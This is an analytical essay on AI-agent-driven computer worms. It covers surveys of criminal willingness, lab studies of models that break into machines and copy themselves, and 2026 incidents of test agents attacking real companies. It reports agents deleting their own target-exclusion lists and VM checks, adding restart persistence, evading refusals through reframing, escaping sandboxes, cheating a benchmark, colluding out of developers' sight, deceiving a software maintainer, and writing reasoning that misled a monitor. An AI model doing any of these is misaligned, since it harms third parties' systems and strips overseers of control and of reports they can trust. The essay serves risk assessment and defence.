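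The years from 1998 to 2008 provide a longer test. Halstead and Righetti think some criminal groups could very likely have built a destructive worm then, and none is known to have released one expecting damage on the scale of a country. But cryptocurrencies did not yet exist, and without them it was hard to collect ransoms from thousands of strangers, so gangs had little to gain from destroying data. By the time destroying data could be profitable, the worms had become much harder to build. Professional criminals have hardly ever had both the motive and the ability, so their record is weak evidence of what they would do with both.

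Evidence from inside the gangs would better show whether they choose not to release worms or can't build them. Leaked messages in which members discussed a worm and rejected it would suggest restraint, as would working self-spreading code that a gang had deliberately confined to one victim's network. Repeated failed attempts would suggest that gangs lack the ability.

### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people who have scored highly in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that at least one actor of each type would be willing, within a year, to release a worm that damages data on many machines, if the actor were able to. The table gives the median answers alongside Halstead and Righetti's own estimates.

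| Type of actor | Authors | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Lone professional hacker | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of ten experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State-level team of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State-level team of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The high figures for hobbyists are easy to understand. There may be a million of them, and one is enough.

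The other rows need more caution. They come from the survey's second round, in December 2025 and January 2026, which only four experts and 13 forecasters completed. With four answers, the median is the midpoint of the middle two, so one changed answer could move it a long way. Halstead and Righetti had recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. The respondents read a 16-page summary without the report's estimates and had no chance to discuss their answers. Individual answers for every type of actor ranged from near zero to more than 60 percent.

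### Why the estimates for criminal teams differ

The three medians are furthest apart for teams of ten experienced hackers, a category that includes the well-known criminal gangs. Halstead and Righetti do not report respondents' reasons for this answer, so any explanation of the disagreement is partly guesswork. Their own estimate of 4 percent is based on the lack of precedents and the small number of such teams compared with lone hackers. They put the plausible range at 2 to 5 percent, which is surprisingly narrow given that they say they have low confidence in it.

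Some of the gap comes from asking about "at least one" team. If there are N teams and each independently has a chance q of being willing in a given year, the chance that at least one is willing is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

The survey suggested there are 100 to 1,000 such teams. If there are 100, Halstead and Righetti's estimate of 4 percent implies that about one team in 2,450 would be willing in a given year, while the experts' 60 percent implies one in 110 and the forecasters' 90 percent implies one in 44. All three groups could therefore believe that nearly every professional team would refuse. The two now think they should have treated the number of actors separately.

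The respondents may also have had different worms in mind. The question covered any worm that damages data on a large number of machines, but the authors justify their low figure by discussing harm to a whole country or the world. Ransomware that spread itself through a few dozen companies might fit the question without causing harm on that scale. The category also includes terrorist organizations, which care less about being prosecuted.

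The absence of an attack from 1998 to 2008 is evidence against the higher estimates. If capable teams existed throughout that period and the annual chance of an attack was 60 percent, the odds of eleven years without one would be about 1 in 24,000. This evidence applies today only if motives have stayed the same, so someone who thinks cryptocurrency has transformed the incentives can reasonably set it aside.

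The survey also asked about ability. Multiplying the medians for writing an elite exploit and for building the rest of the worm gives a team of ten a 2 percent chance of success in a year according to the authors, 0.05 percent according to the experts and 12.5 percent according to the forecasters. Multiplying again by willingness gives a rough annual chance of an attack of 0.08, 0.03 and 11 percent. The authors' and experts' estimates both imply that the present risk from such teams is tiny, but the authors' depends more on restraint and the experts' more on lack of ability. If every team gained the ability tomorrow, the authors' figure would rise only to 4 percent, while the experts' would rise to 60 percent.

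The estimates of ability are already out of date. In the first round, in July and August 2025, respondents estimated when AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write elite exploits within three months. The median expert expected this in the early 2030s and the median forecaster around 2030. The median expert gave a 41 percent chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 if AI reached this level sooner and anyone could download the models. The median forecaster gave 15 percent. Both figures were at least three times what the same people expected without such models.

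In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which produced working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, whereas an earlier Claude model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative and cannot rule out that a freely downloadable model this capable, without safeguards, would meet their standard. The answers about willingness should be less outdated, because they already assumed ability. But a model that could negotiate with thousands of victims at once would remove one of the reasons criminals have for not releasing worms.

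### Botnets and package worms

Neither explanation fits the rest of what criminals have done very well. The list of 17 includes only two worms from after 2008, both released by states, but criminals kept releasing self-spreading code. Dozens of groups ran variants of Mirai, and Shai-Hulud and its descendants infected hundreds of software packages at a time. Halstead and Righetti leave botnets out of their risk estimates because the damage from flooding a website depends heavily on whose website it is.

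Mirai got into cameras with factory passwords, and Shai-Hulud published itself with stolen credentials, so the criminals behind them did not need sophisticated exploits. Better security had made worms harder to build for Windows computers, but much less so for cheap devices and package registries.

The reasons for holding back are also weaker for a botnet. Its operators earn money from devices that keep working, so they benefit from avoiding visible damage, and owners who notice nothing don't call the police. Customers pay the operators, so there are no ransoms to negotiate. Operators who fear the authorities limit which computers their code affects instead of withholding it. Mirai's creators kept it away from the US Defense Department's addresses, and TeamPCP's worm shut down on computers set to Russian. These limits were fragile because anyone with the published code could delete them.

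Many of these operators, including Mirai's creators and the members of TeamPCP, did not belong to the established gangs that the argument about restraint describes. But organized criminals made Storm Worm and Conficker, so professionals have used self-spreading code too. They seem to avoid only the kind that destroys data wherever it goes.

Shai-Hulud is a partial exception even to that, because some versions could delete a victim's files under certain conditions. Its main purpose was still theft, but anyone who copied the published code could remove those conditions. Lone hackers are the most likely to do so. All three groups in the survey thought it almost certain that at least one lone hacker would be willing to release a destructive worm.

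## Worms driven by AI agents: what laboratory tests have shown

A lone hacker who wants to release a worm usually lacks an exploit that works on millions of machines. A worm driven by an AI agent might spread without one, because it can look for a different weakness in each machine it reaches. Researchers have tested parts of this idea since late 2024. In the most complete test, published in June 2026, a worm got into an average of 23 of the 33 machines on an isolated network within a week. All the targets were easier to enter than most real machines, and critics doubt that the results apply to real networks.

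### How an AI-driven worm differs from a fixed one

WannaCry spread with one fixed exploit, the leaked EternalBlue, which Microsoft's patch blocked. In an AI-driven worm, an AI agent decides how to enter each new machine. It examines the machine, guesses at a weakness, writes an attack and tries something else if the attack fails. The weakness may be an unpatched flaw, a reused password or an insecure setting, and no patch exists for the last two. Patching one flaw therefore blocks only one of the worm's many ways in.

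The agent needs a language model, and control over the worm depends partly on where that model runs. If the worm sent its requests to a commercial service, the company could notice and block them. No company can shut off an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the developer's involvement. The worm can install such a model on a captured machine with a powerful graphics processor (GPU), which then handles requests from copies of the worm on weaker machines. The operator pays nothing for this computing power.

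A complete copy of such a worm has three parts: the model's parameters, the prompt containing its instructions, and a harness, ordinary software that lets the model run commands and tracks the results. Together they make the worm large and slow. A capable model's parameters take up many gigabytes, while the Slammer worm fitted into a single packet of data.

### Copying without breaking in

The first tests examined self-replication without hacking. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told two AI systems to replicate themselves and then left them alone. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), reports that the system using Meta's Llama model succeeded in five of ten trials and the one using Alibaba's Qwen in nine.

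In a larger study from the same university, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models in ten trials each. A trial counted as a success only if a separate copy was running on the target device and answering requests. Eleven models managed this. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10 percent at that size to 70 percent for a model with 123 billion parameters.

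These systems already had access to the target device, so the tests measured whether a model could install software, not whether it could break in. The results were still more worrying than those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own models on separate parts of the task and concluded that the risk was small. Some of the difference may come from Pan and colleagues' harness, which made the model plan three steps ahead and list what it still lacked. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks published in 2025, found that five leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication, but that they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly.

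### Breaking in and copying

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) added the missing step. The team, at Palisade Research, gave each agent a target server running a web application with one easily exploited flaw. They prompted the agent to break in, find the server's login details and install a working copy of a model there. The success rates in the table exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

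| Model | Model it copied | Runs refused | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 62% | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 4% | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 0% | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 19% | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 14% | 6 of 37 (16%) |
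| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 10% | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 56% | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Only the Qwen models replicated themselves. The Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers and have no access to their own parameters, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their results still help forecast what open-weight models may soon do. Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months, and both companies have released stronger models since.

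Counting refusals as failures would lower Qwen3.5-122B's success rate from 19 to 7 percent. But refusals would not stop a determined criminal for long. Air and colleagues sometimes avoided them by describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety test, and anyone who has downloaded a model can train it not to refuse.

The team also tested whether copies could make further copies. It rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single prompt. The model broke into the second machine and installed itself there, and its copies went on to the third and fourth, using a different flaw each time. The chain took two hours and 41 minutes and needed no human help.

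Such a chain would often fail. In a controlled version with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rates at the three steps were 19, 9 and 6 percent, which multiply to about a one in a thousand chance of completing all three. A real worm could improve these odds by retrying after failures or attacking many machines at once.

Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy made one attempt an hour and a third of attempts succeeded, K in the growth equation would be about 0.33. The number of copies would then double roughly every two hours, compared with 1.2 hours for WannaCry. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator from Palisade that makes a similar extrapolation, assuming agents would do as well against real machines as they did in the test.

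That assumption is doubtful. Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets had no firewall or intrusion detection, and that each stored its login details where real applications rarely keep them. The agents also received the target's address. In practice, they would have to find servers that are vulnerable, reachable and equipped with a suitable GPU. Few servers on the internet have one, and Air and colleagues think finding those that do would probably be the main obstacle.

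The size of the model files is another problem for an attacker. Qwen3.5-122B is about 119 gigabytes and would take more than two and a half hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Anyone monitoring the network could notice the transfer and the burst of GPU activity that follows. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, the companies most likely to have GPUs. They add that organizations take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

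In some runs the agents, without being told to, downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public site that hosts open-weight models. Copies that do this depend on a central service, as Shai-Hulud depends on package registries, and that service might be able to block them.

The experiment tested whether models can replicate when told to, not whether they would do so without being told. Only the ability matters for a criminal's worm, because the criminal gives the instruction. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about AI getting out of control by itself than about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques.

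### A week on an isolated network

The most thorough test comes from a team led from the University of Toronto. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an unmodified 2025 open-weight model that runs on one GPU. They have withheld the model's name and much of the worm's design to avoid helping criminals.

The researchers' network consisted of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller devices. They planted at least one weakness in each, such as a published software flaw, a default password or an insecure setting. In each of 15 trials, they released the worm from one extra machine and let it run for seven days without intervening.

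The harness divided the work into stages, from finding a machine to installing a copy of the worm on it. At each stage, it made separate calls to the model to propose a plan, compare the plan with earlier failures, choose an action, and judge whether the action had helped. Copies shared the passwords they found. They also reserved targets so that two copies would not attack the same machine, which avoids the repeated infections that overloaded computers during the 1988 Morris worm outbreak.

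On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and installed a running copy on 20.4. The copying continued for an average of 5.1 generations and a maximum of seven. Guan and colleagues state that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70 percent. They probably divided by the 31.3 weaknesses found instead, which gives 73.8 percent. Their figure of 61.8 percent for machines carrying a copy is correct.

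The agent identified the weakness in 82 percent of individual attempts but gained full control in only 44 percent, mainly because the model wrote faulty attack code. One Windows machine had the flaw that EternalBlue exploits, and the agent took it over in 8 of 30 attempts. A conventional worm built around EternalBlue would presumably have done better against that machine, but it could not have entered most of the others.

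Repeated attempts made up for many of the failures. The agent took over the hardest machine in only one of 54 attempts across all the runs. At that rate, 37 attempts give a 50% chance of success, so even a machine where nearly every attempt fails is at risk if many copies keep trying.

The worm could also exploit flaws that were absent from its model's training data. Three such flaws became public in April and May 2026, after the training data ended, and the agent gained control in 41 of 67 attempts when it could read published advisories. Defenders have had a chance to patch between the announcement of a flaw and the first worm to use it. WannaCry appeared two months after Microsoft's patch, but Guan and colleagues think an AI-driven worm could begin using a new flaw within hours of its disclosure.

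However, the worm spread slowly. It took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Its early growth was also roughly linear, whereas earlier worms had grown exponentially. The test set-up may partly explain the linear growth. To run all 15 tests at once, the researchers had the copies send their calls to a shared pool of 30 GPUs, or two for each test. The growth equation assumes that every new copy adds to the worm's capacity to attack, but these copies all drew on the same fixed supply of computing power.

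Because of the shared pool, the 15 runs also did not test whether the worm could sustain itself. Each copy passed its questions back through its parents to the first machine, so switching off that machine should have halted the whole worm. Guan and colleagues designed the worm to avoid this weak point by running its model on captured GPUs, but they tested that step separately. Given the login details of a machine with a GPU, the agent installed a working model and a copy of the worm in 22 of 32 attempts.

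The network was also much easier to attack than a real one. Every machine had a weakness, so the worm did not have to search for a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones. Every machine could also reach all the others, and none ran security software that might have detected or blocked the worm. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of concealment, and it left obvious traces, such as the same passwords on one machine after another. They warn that a criminal could direct the same kind of model to hide its activity, but they did not test how well this would work.

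The result also depended heavily on human programmers. The model often failed to install the worm's software on its own, so the researchers wrote tools that handled most of the installation. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88 percent of the machines it had taken over. Guan and colleagues conclude that small models look harmless in many tests only because the harness is poor. If they are right, a criminal with a freely available model would still need someone able to build a good harness, but it would only have to be built once.

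### How the agent removed its own limits

The unplanned events in these experiments are the most relevant to control. Guan's worm came with a list of addresses it must not attack, such as those of monitoring machines, and each copy checked the list before choosing a target. At various points the agent found the file and deleted the address it was about to attack. Mirai's creators had used a similar list to keep their malware away from the US Defense Department, and it worked until other people edited the code.

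Another safeguard made each new copy check that it was inside a virtual machine before starting. A bug caused the check to fail on some systems, and the copies there shut down. Several times, the agent read the error message, found the code responsible and removed the check, and the copy then started normally. In two runs, without being asked, the agent also set up a copy to restart automatically if someone killed it.

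The model could do all this without any wish to escape. The researchers had told it to enter machines and make copies, and it handled a safeguard that got in the way like any other technical fault. An operator therefore cannot rely on a limit written into such a worm, even if nobody else ever gets the code.

In one run, the researchers accidentally packaged a file containing the network's administrator passwords with the worm. The agent found the file, the copies shared the passwords, and the worm spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers killed the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and set off a second wave. The Morris worm likewise came back after an administrator at the University of Utah killed its copies. Guan and colleagues left this run out of their averages, but it shows that even people who had built a worm and had full access to all 33 machines on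 its network could fail to stop it on the first try.

### Containment outside the agent's reach

The worm never got out of the test network, because its containment (the technical barriers that limit where a program can spread and what it can touch) was in the software that runs the virtual machines from outside. The researchers put it there because they assumed that the agent could disable anything on a machine it controlled.

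This outer software blocked all traffic the researchers had not explicitly allowed. When the worm tried to download something from the internet, a separate server simulated internet access by supplying the download from a stored collection. Further rules stopped the laboratory's own servers from sending traffic out. The worm needed a permit from the outer software before it could start, mainly to keep a researcher from launching it on a laptop by mistake. Another program checked continuously that the barriers were in place.

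The researchers confirmed the results by inspecting each machine independently, because the agent could alter the code that produced the worm's own records. The "worm watcher" that Shoch and Hupp added at Xerox also monitored worms from outside.

A later review found a small gap: a captured machine could have sent one-way messages to the outer software, but not opened a connection to it. The arrangement also depends on the agent not finding an unknown flaw in the software that separates the virtual machines from the host. The model in this worm was probably far too weak to do that, but Air and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has already escaped from a sandbox.

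Containment can also fail because people wrongly believe it is in place. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes security tests in which Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with a partner organization, the test machines were online, and the models attacked real systems as if those systems were part of the exercise. The models were not worms and did not need an unknown flaw to get online. Guan and colleagues recommend that independent experts review the containment for such research separately from its scientific results.

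### Running a model on household devices

Earlier tests relied on data-centre GPUs, which limits where a worm could run its model. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on much cheaper hardware. It suggests that small models may be months away from being able to replicate across household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes, which made up most of the Kimwolf botnet.

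One experiment tested whether everyday devices could run a useful model. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers used 15 off-brand TV boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so they split it across all 15. The model ran, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026).

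At that speed, 1,000 tokens take 43 minutes. If breaking into a machine took 300 calls to the model and each produced 200 tokens, one target would take nearly two days. This fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate that the number of copies would double within days. A worm that doubled every three days would need 60 days to grow from one copy to a million. Defenders would have much more time to respond than they had with WannaCry, though Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to be hard to shut down because it has no central point.

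A second experiment tested whether a small model could set up AI software on unfamiliar equipment. A model with nine billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When small models left notes for later copies, success at this task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones, according to Nolan. A worm that passed on notes this way would become more capable as it spread, without further work by its operator.

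The third experiment covered the whole process. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices, placed the worm on one and told it to find the others, copy itself and install a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

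*Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, adds that GLM-5.2 was installing a model with eight billion parameters. Like Claude in Palisade's test, it was therefore spreading a model other than itself. The smaller model might not have been able to continue the spread on its own.

### Criticism of the household-device tests

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software had started the agents, that the prompt told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He wrote that "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what the headline claimed. Zhou and Freeman had made part of this criticism themselves. Saxton quotes them as saying that the results are an upper bound because the machines required no login, and that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

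Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a small model doing all of this on real devices. His other objections are weaker. People started the test worm and told it to spread, but a criminal would do the same. The test required no login, which is less artificial than it sounds, because some of the TV boxes that Kimwolf infected required none either. However, Kimwolf's operators first had to get past the home router, and the test left that step out.

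The 15 TV boxes in the first experiment also shared one local network, but few homes have that many. Splitting a model between boxes in different homes would require sending data over the internet for every token, which would probably make the model run even more slowly.

Such a botnet would also have modest computing power. According to 华尔街见闻, Zhou and Freeman calculated that a botnet of two million devices, the size of Kimwolf, could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once. The site reports a total output of 80,000 tokens a second, equivalent to 40 high-end data-centre GPUs. At the speed measured in the experiment, the total would be only about 52,000 tokens a second. Either figure is small for one of the largest botnets ever found, but it would be enough to keep many slow attacks going at the same time.

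Very small models also make elementary mistakes. Saxton gave a one-billion-parameter model control of three devices in his home, and it switched on a garage light that did not exist. That model was far smaller than any in Anthropic's experiments, so his result mainly shows that the cheapest devices cannot yet run a capable agent by themselves.

### No known case outside a laboratory

Nobody has publicly documented an AI-driven worm spreading outside a laboratory. Guan and colleagues say their worm has never run outside its isolated network, and they will not release the code publicly. Shai-Hulud's creators said AI had written much of its code, but each copy of the worm followed fixed instructions.

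The closest known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. According to Guan and colleagues, the attackers bypassed the safeguards of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had it carry out 80 to 90 percent of the work. Humans stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each operation. The agent did not copy itself, and it ran on a commercial service whose operator could cut off the attackers' access.

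A large AI-driven worm would probably have been noticed, since thousands of machines would suddenly have been downloading and running language models. A small one inside a single company would be harder to recognize, because an agent that tries passwords and adapts to each machine can look much like a human intruder.

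## What the cases imply for criminals running AI agents without containment

Criminals already use AI agents to break into companies, steal data and demand ransoms, and they can profit from this without building an AI-driven worm. Criminals have lost control of worms and botnets that could do only what their code specified. AI agents choose many of their own actions, which makes them harder to predict. Containing an agent takes time and money, and most of the harm it would prevent would fall on other people. Criminals who run agents will therefore probably lose control of some of them too.

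### Testing the argument

The past cases are weaker evidence for this argument than their number suggests. Researchers study malware that was large or went wrong, and nobody knows how many botnets quietly did what their operators wanted. Mirai's creators and TeamPCP also chose to give up exclusive control when they published their code. That leaves fewer clear accidents. Daniel Kaye crashed German routers that he wanted to infect, Kimwolf's operators flooded the anonymity network they hoped to use, and WannaCry could not match payments to victims. Criminals evidently make such mistakes, but it is impossible to tell from these cases how often.

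How much an agent decides depends on its operator. An agent that sorts stolen files has few ways to act unexpectedly, while one told to find vulnerable companies and rob them makes almost every decision itself. The argument therefore applies mainly to criminals who delegate a lot.

A researcher can contain an agent by cutting it off from the internet, but a criminal's agent is useless unless it can reach other people's computers. The criminal could enforce a list of permitted targets with software outside the agent's reach, or approve each action himself, though approval would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes a criminal agent designed to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. At ten seconds each, approving them all would take a person about 278 hours, or seven working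 weeks.

Some operators have switched off the checks they already had. PCrisk's *AI Agents Are Now Running Cyberattacks Unsupervised* describes logs from Hermes, an open-source agent, found alongside scripts for attacking Thailand's Ministry of Finance. The operator had turned on "YOLO mode", which in such tools generally means running commands without asking first.

Criminals set limits when doing so takes little effort and protects them, as Mirai's creators and TeamPCP did. But they wrote those limits into the malware, where an agent can delete them, as one did in the Toronto laboratory test. Criminals are therefore most likely to use the kind of limit that an agent can most easily remove.

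### What criminals have done with agents

In 2025 most documented criminal use of AI still left people in charge of each step. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the groups the company had banned were fitting AI into their existing methods, and the 2026 report of the same title still described them as typically combining AI with traditional tools. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and about two thirds had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Someone who runs a program written with AI has the same control problems as any earlier malware author.

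A criminal group used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organizations within a month, according to OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*. The victims included healthcare organizations and emergency services.

By 2026, agents were doing more of the attackers' work. Alger (2026) reports an intrusion in which an agent took over once the attackers were inside. It collected cloud credentials, used them to find a key to another server, and copied a database it could reach from there.

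Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the fullest account, covering operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Another criminal group found an attack that worked on one AI company and repeated it against about thirty others in four days. A French-speaking activist working alone tracked 42 organizations and got into at least 14 of them.

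People usually still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and decided how to make money from it. Anthropic also notes that more autonomy did not always mean more harm, since a person directed every step of some of the most serious break-ins.

These reports cannot show how common such operations are. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and each company sees only what happens on its own service. Criminals who run open-weight models on their own machines would not appear in any developer's records.

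Many operators also avoid using accounts in their own names. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys to AI services, and the ShinyHunters affiliates switched to their victims' keys during break-ins. The agent that Poireault describes looked for AI models that other people had left exposed on the internet and used them to plan its attacks, so the owners paid for the computing and no provider could ban the operators' account. Its instructions covered about 74 tools, including ones for managing botnets and reinfecting machines that their owners had cleaned. Researchers at Symantec captured the instructions with a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. The honeypot did not run the tools, so the instructions show what the operators planned but not how well the agent would have followed the plan.

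### A ransom that may have been impossible to collect

There seems to be no public case of a criminal's agent clearly exceeding its operator's wishes. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because criminals rarely publish their failures and investigators usually see the damage but not the operator's instructions.

The closest case dates from June 2026. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first ransomware attack run from start to finish by an AI agent. The agent entered an exposed server through a known flaw, then attacked a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It also deleted entire databases.

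The agent had generated a random encryption key and displayed it once, without saving or sending it. Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the records even by paying. That may be slightly too strong, because the agent evidently read the output of its commands, so the key could have survived in its log. The agent also wrote that it had backed up the databases to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

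The ransom payment address is a standard example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, which language models will have seen many times in training. It is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoins over the years. The model may have filled in the address from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger, or the operator may control the address. Sysdig could not tell which, because it never saw the agent's instructions.

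If the operator wanted to be paid, the agent probably failed him by losing the key, and perhaps also by giving the wrong address. He would then have lost control of effect, much as WannaCry's operators did through their payment error. But he may have told the agent to destroy the data, or he may not have cared. A person also did more than "start to finish" implies. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said that someone had set up the servers and chosen the victim. The agent also used a database password it had not found during the attack, so somebody had probably obtained it earlier.

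The operator returned within three weeks of Sysdig's report. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agent now used a purpose-built encryption program instead of writing its own commands. The program encrypts each victim's key so that only the holder of a matching private key can recover it, which makes a ransom worth paying. The agent still chose how to get the program onto the target, and worked through six versions of a script in under five and a half minutes. Nobody knows why the operator changed the method, but he may have noticed the lost key and stopped trusting the agent with the part of the attack that earned money.

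### Agents that left their tests in 2026

AI developers provide better evidence because they know what they asked their agents to do. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test. The models had found a previously unknown flaw, used it to reach the internet and broken into Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on a security benchmark and had helped each other through an internal message board without OpenAI's knowledge.

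The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations. As mentioned earlier, these tests were online by mistake, after a misunderstanding with the testing company Irregular. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of text in a simulated network, and they could reach real networks without escaping the test environment.

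In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name and got into a database of customer or other production records. Each time it recognized that the company was real and carried on, in two runs because it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the Python package registry. It needed an email address to register, and it tried several ways to get money for a phone number before finding an email provider that did not require one. The package was available for less than an hour, but 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database, although it had not known the company existed when it published the package.

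An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It then worked out that the target was real and stopped.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after failing to abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The first two companies Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic did not learn of the earliest ones for months.

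Other developers had similar incidents. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta said that Irregular had misconfigured the test and let the model go online (quoted in Willison, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular denied that the model had escaped and said the fault was the same one Anthropic had disclosed (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). Google confirmed in September that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

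Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. In the most serious case, according to Alspach (2026) in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. Some of the institute's prompts were faulty, but Scientific American reports that in some runs agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

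### Anthropic's changed explanation

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. The prompts said there was no internet access and did not specify which systems were off limits, so the models could reasonably have mistaken real companies for part of a simulation. Nobody had checked the connections beforehand or watched the tests live.

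In September Anthropic withdrew part of this explanation because it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. A closer analysis found that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and were willing to do harm to complete a task. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may also have stopped by chance, since it continued its attack in most reruns.

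The model's reasoning also misled a monitor that Anthropic tested on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model had repeatedly written that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. An agent's summaries could similarly mislead a criminal who reads them to check what it is doing.

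In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models' output correctly identified the test as a simulation before they did harm. The company was also assessing its own products, though it has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the incidents.

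These incidents show that agents can exceed intended limits even when professionals run them and try to prevent it, but we can't estimate from them how often criminals' agents would do so. A criminal wants his agent to attack real systems, so he would not mind if it failed to notice that they were real. But he might well mind if it attacked the wrong company because of a shared name, or infected a security firm that then studied his malware. Anthropic says its usual filters, which it had switched off for the tests, would have blocked all three attacks. An open-weight model on a criminal's own machine has no such filters unless he adds them.

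### What changes for spread and effect

An ordinary worm can use only the routes its makers gave it, though they may misjudge where those routes lead, as NotPetya's makers probably did. An operator who wants to contain an AI agent has to anticipate routes the agent may devise later. Mythos 5 published a package without anyone suggesting it, and then could not control who installed it.

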